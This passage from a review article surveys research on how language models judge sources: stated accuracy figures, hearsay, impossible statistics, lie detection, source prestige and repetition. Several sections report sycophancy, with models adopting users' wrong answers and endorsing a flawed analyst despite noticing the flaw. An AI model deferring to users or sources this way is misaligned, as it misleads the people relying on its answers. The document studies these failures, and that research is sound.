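Gemma and Claude clearly responded to the figure. GPT-5.4 hardly did, and Qwen's three rates are equal within the margin of error. The two Gemma models differed greatly, since the small one barely distinguished 5% from 95%. But the two experiments also differed in their questions, wording and use of written reasoning, so size may not fully explain the gap.

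A model that switched more often may have responded better to the information it had, because every suggestion in the table was wrong but the models had no way of knowing that. MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten options. With ten, if a source is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other options, its suggestion of X multiplies the odds of X against the model's own answer by 81. The model should then switch to X unless it previously considered its own answer more than 81 times as likely. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly on its own, so it should often have deferred to such a source, unless it was very sure of the answers it had right. Gemma's switch rate of 58.6% may be closer to the correct rate than GPT-5.4's 9.6%. Ravikiran and Vohra accordingly don't claim that any of the models deferred too much.

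Switching to X can be justified even when the source is said to be right only 20% of the time. On a ten-option question, such a source beats chance and multiplies the odds of X by 2.25, which is enough to change the answer in a close call. On a four-option question, 20% is worse than chance, so the source should never cause a switch to X. The lowest switch rates are also hard to interpret because Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often the models switched to X when the added sentence named no source. A rate of 1% or 2% could be ordinary inconsistency.

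Every model followed the "subject expert", whose accuracy was not stated, more often than the source with a stated accuracy of 90%. This could be reasonable if experts are right more than 90% of the time on these questions, or it could mean that a familiar label influences the models more than a number does. The statement that most people had chosen X swayed the models on 12.5% of questions overall, compared with 41.1% for the expert.

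### Deference to users and to other sources

In a third experiment, reported in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave MMLU-Pro questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They too attributed a wrong answer to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and all four models adopted that answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

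Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. They argue that much of it happens because models misjudge evidence, giving a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. The usual explanation is that training for human approval teaches models to please. If that were the main cause, models should favor the user's opinion over other people's. But when the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. Models also followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see their answers.

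A model that resists users' suggestions may simply resist suggestions from any source. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time, which makes Opus look much more robust. When the suggestion came from a source such as an expert, a textbook or a tool, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. If H is the adoption rate for these trustworthy sources and F is the rate for users, z(H) − z(F) is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. By this measure, Sonnet, the more sycophantic model, distinguished more sharply between a user's opinion and better-supported information, though it gave too much weight to both.

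Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. They reduced agreement with credible sources as well as with users, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the large models.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a common cause inside two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of parameters whose removal should reduce it, and set them to zero. The models then followed users less often, but they also followed credible sources less often, even when the source was correcting a mistake. Their general abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same. When they repeated it using different examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same, so the two behaviours depend on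 some, but not all, of the same parameters.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments give conflicting results on whether models respond to stated accuracy at all, partly because they measure the response differently. A log-odds shift captures any change in belief, whereas a switch happens only when X overtakes the model's first choice. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90%, and a source multiplies the odds of X by 27. X overtakes the model's answer if it started at 8%, but not if it started at 2%. The model gave the source the same weight in both cases but switched only in the first.

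The choice of wrong option therefore matters. Ravikiran and Vohra picked theirs at random, while Shapira and colleagues used the one another model found most plausible. A plausible wrong option starts closer to the model's top choice, so a modest change in the weight given to the source can change the answer. This might help explain why GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated accuracy in the first experiment while the GPT-5.6 models responded in the second, though the models themselves also differ. GPT-5.4 could have been adjusting its confidence without changing the letter it chose.

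For the same reason, a rising switch rate shows only that a model gives more weight to a source with a higher stated accuracy, not that it gives the right amount. None of these experiments measured log-odds shifts in a large model, so it is unknown how closely such models match the formula, or whether they would treat a claim from a worse-than-chance source as evidence that the claim is false. A switch rate near zero wouldn't show that they do, because a model that ignores such a source would also have one.

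### Facts and hearsay

People seldom say what percentage of the time a source is right. More often, they state something as fact or report that somebody said it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compares these two wordings in 15 model configurations. Each item describes a situation and a conclusion it suggests, such as wet ground and umbrellas suggesting that it has rained. Another sentence then makes the conclusion more or less likely. For example, news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduces this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the model states the probability of the conclusion.

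When the prompt presented the sentence as a fact, all 15 configurations moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. When the prompt used "someone said", 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, the experiment didn't establish a difference.

The theory requires a report to move the conclusion less than the fact itself would, because a report is weaker evidence unless the speaker is perfectly reliable. How much less is unclear, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the conclusion, and the reliability of an unnamed "someone" is unknown. Jhang therefore does not claim that the models' conclusions moved too much or too little.

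In the first seven configurations, models also moved in the wrong direction more often when the information was hearsay. Jhang takes this as a sign that the models don't just give hearsay less weight, since less weight alone would never reverse the direction. But the stated probabilities vary somewhat from one call to the next, and this random variation reverses more answers when the true movement is smaller, which could explain the extra reversals.

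### When nobody states the figure

A model that follows a stated accuracy has not necessarily learned to judge sources, because someone else has already done the judging and the model accepts the figure without checking it. The model could be treating "correct 90% of the time" like the word "expert" or a confident tone, as something that tends to accompany true statements. The figure is just as easy to fake, since a dishonest source can state any percentage. An experimenter has to withhold the figure to test whether a model can judge reliability.

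*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game about two urns. A share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue. The model sees one chip from a hidden urn. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is truthful 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know that figure. The model has to state how reliable it thinks the participant is before it estimates which urn the chips came from.

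A report of a red chip can come about in two ways, through a truthful report of a red chip or a false report of a blue one. If the participant is truthful with probability q, the report shifts the log-odds of the red urn by

ln[(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) ÷ ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))]

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, this is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. A chip the model sees for itself has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so a reported chip should get a little over half that weight. At q = 0.5, the report should get no weight.

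The models often stated exactly 0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in about 30% of games and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 73%, while Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always gave either 0.5 or complete trust. The models almost never expressed mild distrust, and at most 1.4% of any configuration's answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Arnold and colleagues conclude that these models decide first whether to assess the participant at all and then, separately, how much to trust them.

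The most common justification for 0.5 was that the participant had no track record. The formula for learning from a track record does give 0.5 for a listener with no evidence and no other expectations. But most people have little reason to lie about the colour of a chip. Opus also used the lack of a record to justify 0.9 in one answer, so the stated reason doesn't determine the number.

Irrelevant descriptions of participants often changed a model's reliability ratings, even when the rest of the prompt stayed the same. At high reasoning effort, Luna declined to assess 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white, giving them a rating of 0.5. When it did assess participants, it rated the Black participants slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81. With the refusals included, the average rating was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Arnold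 and colleagues attribute this difference to training that discourages models from using race in their judgments. Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference on comparable descriptions, and Terra discarded reports from white participants more often.

A general warning made the results worse. When the prompt added that the participant's reports "are not always accurate", Luna at low effort refused to assess 72% of Black participants, up from 34%, and 37% of white participants, up from 13%. In the cases it did assess, its trust fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. The warning was true and would have justified a small reduction in trust, but Luna mainly responded by discarding more reports.

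A reliability of 0.5 can also rest on different amounts of evidence. One listener may know nothing about a participant, while another has seen 50 true reports and 50 false ones. Both should give the next report no weight. But if that report turns out to be true, the first listener's estimate rises to 2/3 and the second's only to 52/103, or 0.505. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two cases in a model by checking how much its estimate changes after further evidence, but not from a single stated number.

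Arnold and colleagues provided such evidence in a twelve-round version of the game. They scored each stated reliability as a forecast of whether the report was true, and showed the model the participant's chip after each round. Luna at low effort began at 0.51 on average and rose to 0.76. A listener with no initial expectations who has checked eleven reports, 80% of them true, should reach (8.8 + 1)/13, or 0.75. Luna's average was therefore close to the correct value at the start and the end, but that alone doesn't show that it made a similar calculation in between. When Luna was scored the same way but didn't see the chips, it stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Seeing the chips also removed most of the difference in stated reliability between Black and white participants with identical records, which fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested.

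## Judging a source by what it says

A listener who has no track record or stated accuracy for a source can still examine the report itself, which is the content side of epistemic vigilance. Researchers have tested language models on statistical analyses, where arithmetic can expose an error, and on ordinary human statements, where there is often no way to detect one. The models could usually find an impossible statistic when told to look for one, but they seldom checked when combining several sources. On human statements they did little better than chance, and whether they were too trusting or too suspicious depended on the kind of statement and on the instructions.

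### Four sources in a work chat

Pradhan and Goley gave six models a thread from a workplace chat and asked for a single number. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner offers an impression, an analyst on the team reports a calculation, and a colleague passes on figures from a bank and from one of the company's customers. In the marketing version, the number is the revenue a campaign earned per dollar of advertising, and in the public health version, it is the share of a county's residents who have an infection.

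The analyst's message comes in six forms. In the venture capital version they are:

- a bare claim that the analyst's model gives 75% retention
- the same claim with a sound method (18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups)
- the sound method with a valid 95% confidence interval of 72–78%
- the sound method with an impossible interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value
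- technical jargon that doesn't suit the task, with a statistic
- the same jargon without the statistic

The researchers also varied which sources agreed, whether the sources had a stake in the answer, and whether the partner's seniority was apparent. This produced 2,304 combinations per scenario, and each model answered each combination 20 times.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index (SPI). If a is the analyst's figure, c the average of the other sources' figures and ŷ the model's estimate, then

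SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

Suppose the analyst reports 75% while the partner, the bank and the customer report 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. A model that answers 66% has an SPI of (66 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 20/29, or 0.69. An SPI of 0 means the model's answer matched the average of the other three, and an SPI of 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. Averaging all four figures gives 53.25% and an SPI of 0.25. The index measures only influence, and because the scenarios have no true answer, nobody can say which SPI would have been correct.

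### Why the interval is impossible

A 95% confidence interval shows how far an estimate could plausibly be off because of the limited size of the sample. For a share p measured on n accounts, it extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0088 = 0.017. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's impossible interval is 0.06 points wide, which is 58 times too narrow. Since the width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would need about 8 million accounts. The valid interval of 72–78% is wider than the formula gives, which is unsurprising for an analyst who has corrected for several comparisons.

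Anyone who knows the formula can find this flaw from the message alone. Finding the public health flaw requires specialist knowledge. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data, where the valid version has 0.71. Errors in the two measurements limit the correlation to about 0.75, and the highest published values are around 0.87.

The marketing flaw is more debatable. The analyst ran an experiment across 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003 instead of 0.006. One way to calculate a p-value is to compare the result with every possible way of assigning seven of the 14 regions to the campaign. There are 3,432 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or 0.00029. But the analyst doesn't say they used this test. An ordinary t-test based on the interval in the message would give a p-value of about 0.00004 against the hypothesis that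 the campaign only broke even, so a model that accepts the reported figure hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### How much the impossible statistics counted

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average compared with the bare claim. Hinting that sources had a stake in the answer changed it by only 0.018, though the hints were oblique, and the partner's seniority made no difference. Technical vocabulary alone had little effect, since the unsuitable jargon had only slightly more influence than the bare claim.

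Impossible statistics, however, helped the analyst. Adding them to the method raised the SPI about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics deserve no more credit than no statistics, which would make the increase zero.

The results differ greatly between scenarios, which the average does not show. The next table uses another of the paper's measures, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. If all four had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

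| Model | Venture capital: method only | Valid interval | Impossible interval | Public health: method only | Valid correlation | Impossible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
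| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the venture capital scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval, which is what Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should do. The other three models gave some credit, but less than for the valid interval. The abstract's claim that models give impossible intervals the same weight as valid ones is therefore too strong, at least by this measure. The measure also includes cases where other sources sided with the analyst.

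In public health, all six models gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one. A reader who doesn't know the ceiling could sensibly do the same, because a higher correlation normally indicates a better model. In marketing, the impossible p-value gave the analyst between 0 and 4 points more influence than the valid one.

The models' direct judgments of credibility show the same difference. Across the three scenarios, they named the analyst with impossible statistics as the most credible source 76–100% of the time. In venture capital alone, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time when the interval was valid and 52% when it was impossible. When asked separately which source was least trustworthy, Opus named the analyst with the impossible interval 31% of the time.

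The jargon result also has an exception in OLMo, which chose the analyst who used unsuitable jargon with a statistic as the most credible source in 78% of cases, compared with 26–37% for the other models.

### Finding the flaw and using it

To check whether the models could recognise the flaws, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the correlation 75–97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. For the marketing p-value, the rates ranged from 0% to 23%. When the unsuitable methods came with statistics, the models identified them at least 76% of the time.

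The models rarely raised the problem in the group chat. Another model classified the written reasoning of the five models whose reasoning was visible. These five questioned the impossible interval in 12–29% of cases, and the marketing and public health statistics in 1–6%. Even when they questioned the interval, they often endorsed the analyst. Sonnet did so in 48% of such cases, Opus in 65% and Haiku in 77%. In one, Opus called the figure "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and gave 75% as its own estimate.

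These classifications are rough. One of the researchers read 100 samples of reasoning and found questioning in 24. The classifying model marked 21, but only 13 samples were in both groups. The overall rates are probably about right, but the rates of endorsement after questioning depend on identifying the right cases.

The review and the chat differ in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. The review prompt told the model it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to find problems, while the chat asked for an estimate. Models may have overlooked the flaw in the chat because nobody asked them to check, rather than because other sources were present.

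### Asking the models to check

Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the chat prompt. Telling the models to think critically about all sources had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered trust in impossible statistics, but usually lowered it in valid ones too. The most explicit instruction was a checklist that had the models compare the precision with the sample size, look for correlations above known limits, and ask whether the method suited the study. This prompt is unrealistically helpful because its author had to know in advance which errors to expect.

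The table shows the SPI when the analyst was alone in disagreeing, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Model | Impossible, usual prompt | Impossible, checklist | Valid, usual prompt | Valid, checklist | Gap, usual prompt | Gap, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
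| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that clearly lost trust in impossible statistics also lost some trust in valid ones. Sonnet's SPI for valid statistics, for example, fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

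However, the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. It also changed their general readiness to trust the analyst, which rose in some models and fell in others. GPT-5.4 came closest to the desired result, with a large drop in trust for impossible statistics and a small one for valid ones. A model that criticises every claim it reviews will probably always find something wrong with a valid one, which would explain why some of the distrust spread to valid statistics.

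Written reasoning didn't solve the problem. The four models that can run with it on or off gave similar weight overall to valid and impossible statistics in both modes.

### What happens inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They first used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the prompt from this activity. To build each probe, they took the difference between the average activity on prompts with a sound method and the average on prompts with an unsuitable one. The probe classifies a new prompt by which average its activity is closer to. They tested each probe in a different scenario from the one it was built in, so that it couldn't succeed just by matching the words of a particular message. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

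The probe for distinguishing sound from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, but its scores rose to 0.87 and 0.88 when the models saw the analyst's claim alone. The paper interprets this as a signal of numerical validity that is present when the claim appears alone and disappears in the chat.

The evidence for that signal is weaker than it looks from the figures. In isolation, a probe built on the public health scenario scored 0.00 on venture capital, meaning that it called every valid interval impossible and vice versa. Pradhan and Goley count this as 1.00 because the probe still separates the two groups. But a shared signal for "these numbers can't be right" should point the same way in both scenarios. The probe could be responding to something simpler, such as the number of digits.

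In the chat, a probe built and tested within the venture capital scenario still scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the model's activity distinguished the two intervals, or at least their unusual digits. The probe results therefore show only that the researchers found no common signal for three quite different statistical flaws just before the model starts to answer. The model might still represent each flaw separately, or in a way that these probes can't detect.

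A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also used causal tracing to test whether the model uses it. They added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, which changed the first digit of the estimate. They then restored the original activity one layer at a time and measured how much of the original prediction returned. In Qwen, the description mattered most in the earlier layers. Its influence was large when the analyst was the only one to disagree and almost zero when most sources agreed with the analyst. The results for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical.

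Tracing shows that the description of the method helps cause the estimate. It can't show whether the model understands the method or recognises the style of competent analysis, because the description would affect the estimate either way. The researchers traced all three scenarios in Qwen but only the venture capital one in OLMo, and made both models answer without reasoning first.

Over successive stages of OLMo's training, the difference in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn to reason from the numbers they receive but get little practice checking them, because published statistics are nearly always consistent.

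### Surface reaction or incomplete judgment

A careful human reader would also give more weight to 2,400 accounts than to a partner's impression. If the description is true, it is evidence about the quality of the estimate, and Pradhan and Goley accept that weighing it is reasonable. Most of the models gave little credit to jargon that didn't suit the task, which would be unexpected if they were reacting only to technical style.

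Even so, the experiment can't show that the models recognised a suitable method. The two descriptions share almost no wording, and in venture capital the description of the sound method is also more concrete, since it names the data and the period they cover. A preference for concrete detail would produce much the same result. A source can also fake a description of its method as easily as it can fake a stated accuracy.

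How far an impossible interval should lower trust depends on how it came about. Suppose that 95% of analysts are honest, that honest ones print such an interval by mistake in 1% of reports, and that those who invent their results do so in 10%. The odds that the analyst is honest are then

(0.95 × 0.01) : (0.05 × 0.10) = 1.9 : 1

so the probability of honesty falls from 95% to 66%. If honest mistakes and inventions produced impossible intervals equally often, it wouldn't fall at all. The calculation of retention might then still be sound even though the interval is wrong.

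So a model that notices the flaw and still relies mainly on the analyst may be making a defensible choice. Trusting the analyst more because of the impossible interval is harder to defend. In venture capital, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided this but did not go further and lower their trust, which looks like a reasonable but incomplete judgment. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo were closer to using precise numbers as a surface cue.

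### True and false statements by people

The impossible interval contradicts the sample size in the same message. Most lies contain no such contradiction, so a listener who has only the wording must look for weaker signs, such as missing detail.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested how well this works with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used 700 statements from five published collections, of which 416 (59%) were true. Each prompt included a description of one of seven theories of deception, and the model classified the statement as truthful or deceptive. In half the runs, the model also received passages from the scientific literature on that theory.

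Without the passages, the models correctly judged 62.1% of the true statements and 43.8% of the lies. With them, the figures were 59.7% and 47.0%. Overall accuracy was about 54.6% either way, which is also typical of people. A program that called every statement true would have scored 59%.

The verdicts carry very little information. Without the passages, the models called 43.8% of lies deceptive, but also 37.9% of true statements. A verdict of "deceptive" should therefore multiply the odds of a lie by 43.8/37.9, or 1.16, which raises the probability from 41% to 44%.

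The next table shows how results from the runs without passages varied by collection and theory. According to the detail theory, honest accounts should contain more details and complications. According to the leakage theory, liars' emotions should show. According to truth-default theory, most communication is honest and people tend to believe it. Each cell gives the accuracy on true statements, then on lies.

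| Statements | True statements | Detail theory | Leakage theory | Truth-default theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 100 of 200 | 71% / 70% | 96% / 30% | 100% / 4% |
| Opinions about friends | 100 of 200 | 42% / 61% | 69% / 37% | 92% / 10% |
| Court testimony | 60 of 121 | 61% / 50% | 53% / 74% | 90% / 28% |
| Denials of cheating | 94 of 112 | 52% / 49% | 25% / 76% | 85% / 17% |
| Denials of cheating, full interviews | 62 of 67 | 71% / 50% | 32% / 90% | 71% / 40% |

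With the leakage theory, the models classified most of the fake hotel reviews as truthful, but classified three quarters of the students who truthfully denied cheating as liars. With truth-default theory, they classified most statements of every kind as truthful. The last row is unreliable for lies because it contains only five liars.

The measure z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of lies that the models call deceptive and F is the same share for true statements, again separates bias from discrimination. For the hotel reviews, it is between 1.0 and 1.2 with all three theories, although the share of lies caught ranges from 4% to 70%. For the opinions about friends and the shorter denials of cheating, it is below 0.2 with all three. The theory in the prompt mostly changed how readily the models called a statement deceptive, while their ability to tell lies from true statements depended on the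 material. The hotel reviews date from 2011, so the models may also have seen them in training.

Overall accuracy can hide how few lies the models catch. Across all collections, with and without the passages, the models scored 57.9% with truth-default theory and 55.2% with the verifiability approach, which tells them to look for checkable details. But they caught only 12.8% of the lies with truth-default theory, compared with 78.3% with the verifiability approach. Truth-default theory scored higher overall only because most of the statements were true. With equal numbers of truths and lies, and accuracy on each unchanged, the scores would have been about 51% and 59%.

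The prompts always included a theory, so this experiment can't show how suspicious the models are by default. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) covers 12 studies of an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and how suspicious the model was also depended on the material. It was too trusting when people gave opinions of their friends and too suspicious when people denied cheating. Its best accuracy was 57.7%. In one study, it correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements (Michigan State University, 2025). Models' low accuracy on honest scorekeepers may therefore come more from the scorekeeper game than from a general tendency to accuse.

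Other results from 2025 suggest that models are too trusting. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* found that reasoning models judged fewer statements true than other models did, but still more than people do. Several advanced models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, judged true statements well but lies poorly. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), apparently summarising the same experiment, reports that reasoning models judged 59.3% of statements true and the others 71.0%, though the gap was not consistent across models.

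Lies that people embed in mostly true accounts are even harder to detect. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a language model specialised in detecting deception correctly judged 76% of the true statements but only 35% of the deceptive ones, in a set split about evenly between the two. A Llama 3 model trained on these statements reached 64% accuracy, the best result of any method in the study.

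Models' explanations suggest what they rely on. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral model gave for its verdicts. These mostly concerned whether a statement was factually accurate and seldom whether the speaker meant to deceive. When the model accepted a lie, it often cited an honest tone, emotion or consistency, all of which a liar can supply. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that rewording a statement can change the verdict of a text-based lie detector.

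## Names, repetition and motives as cues

Wording alone rarely exposes a lie, so listeners also consider who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. Language models tend to prefer official and well-known sources, which is often sensible. But in one set of experiments, repeating a claim outweighed that preference, even when all the repetitions came from a single source. There is less evidence on motives, and the remedies tested so far protect models from bad advice mostly by making them follow less advice of any kind.

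### Invented sources for invented facts

A model that sides with a famous newspaper may be responding to the kind of source it is, to what it learned about that paper in training, or to its own knowledge of the disputed fact. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled out the last two by inventing the facts and the sources. They took records of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and made altered copies that each differed in one value, such as a date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. The model is given both records in a pair as tables, each attributed to a source, and asked for the disputed value. The source may be a government agency (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a private person or a social media account.

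The researchers measure source preference (SP), the change in the probability of an answer when the prompt names the sources. With P(A) as the model's probability for answer A, rescaled so that the two answers add up to 1,

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60% when the tables have no sources, and 75% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media account. The registry then has an SP of +15 percentage points over the account. Subtracting the 60% removes any preference for the value itself. Many models also favour the table in a certain position, so the researchers show every pair in both orders.

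SP depends on the model's starting probability, unlike a log-odds shift. A source that triples the odds of A raises its probability from 50% to 75%, but from 90% to only 96%. SP therefore understates how much weight a model gives a source when the model strongly prefers one position.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred agencies and newspapers to private persons and social media accounts, and agencies ranked first overall. Every model was also consistent, so one that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to persons also preferred agencies to persons.

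The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. To test whether they just favoured large numbers, the researchers changed the label "circulation" to "Article ID" and kept the numbers. The preference disappeared, which means the models were responding to popularity. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

### The same claim twice

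The researchers then set one government agency against social media accounts in three arrangements. The table shows the average change in SP for each arrangement, compared with a single account opposing the agency once.

| Who makes the opposing claim | Sources | Times the table appears | Average change in SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts, named above one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
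| One account, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

When two social media accounts each had their own table, all 13 models switched from preferring the government to preferring social media. One account that repeated itself had almost 90% of this effect and also reversed the preference in every model. The reversal therefore didn't require a second witness, which might have been a reasonable basis for it. When two accounts shared one table, the models still preferred the government.

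Probability theory suggests a different pattern. Suppose the agency is right 95% of the time, each account is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If there are only two possible answers and both start out equally likely, the agency multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each account multiplies the odds of the other answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The agency's answer then has a probability of 83% against one account and 54% against two, whose combined factor is 16. If one account posts the same table twice, the factor stays at 4 and the probability stays at 83%. A listener could reasonably suspect that two accounts named above one table are not independent and give them less weight, but would have no similar reason to count one account twice.

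Repetition affected Gemma-3-4B much more than the source's name did. Without repetition, the agency had an advantage of only 3.4 points over a social media account, while repetition moved the model 33.2 points. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama of the 13 models returned to its original ranking. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition to 7.2 points and raised the agency's advantage to 9.1, just enough for the agency to come out ahead.

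### Copies and independent observations

Zhang and colleagues found much less sensitivity to repetition in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Their benchmark contains 500 fictional scenarios that distinguish the original observer of an event from messengers who pass the observation on. Repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 percentage points. Having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by a further 58.7 points, which is roughly how a careful listener would respond. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

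The two studies may be compatible. Schuster and colleagues tested older models, repeated whole tables word for word, and left the model to detect that the name above two tables was the same. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios describe where each report came from. Models may handle repetition well when the text explains it but poorly when they have to detect it.

The benchmark also tests the effect of the order of the reports in the prompt. A later event can make an earlier observation out of date, so the time of an event is relevant evidence, but the position of a report in the text is not. Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows how much each changed the models' choices, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

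| Model | Time of the event | Position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | 0.2 |

GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 responded almost entirely to the time of the event. Qwen3.5-27B responded to both time and position, so a model can use the right evidence and a surface cue at once. Its response to position was also fragile, falling from 41.8 to 16.0 points in a rerun that added irrelevant text about as long as a restatement of the facts. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, every kind of added text increased the effect of position.

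Repetition also occurs within a conversation. Basta and colleagues had a user reject a model's answer and keep insisting on another one. Across different kinds of pressure, models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first challenge. This suggests that later challenges added little, but the pattern could also arise because the questions on which a model gives in most easily drop out first. If a model gives in 80% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, it gives in 45% of the time overall at the first challenge. On the questions where it held firm, it gives in only 23% of the time at the second, even though its probability of giving in on each question hasn't changed.

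### Real outlets and realistic documents

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B text from the homepages of 2,302 real news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets by criteria such as factual accuracy, transparency and how they correct errors.

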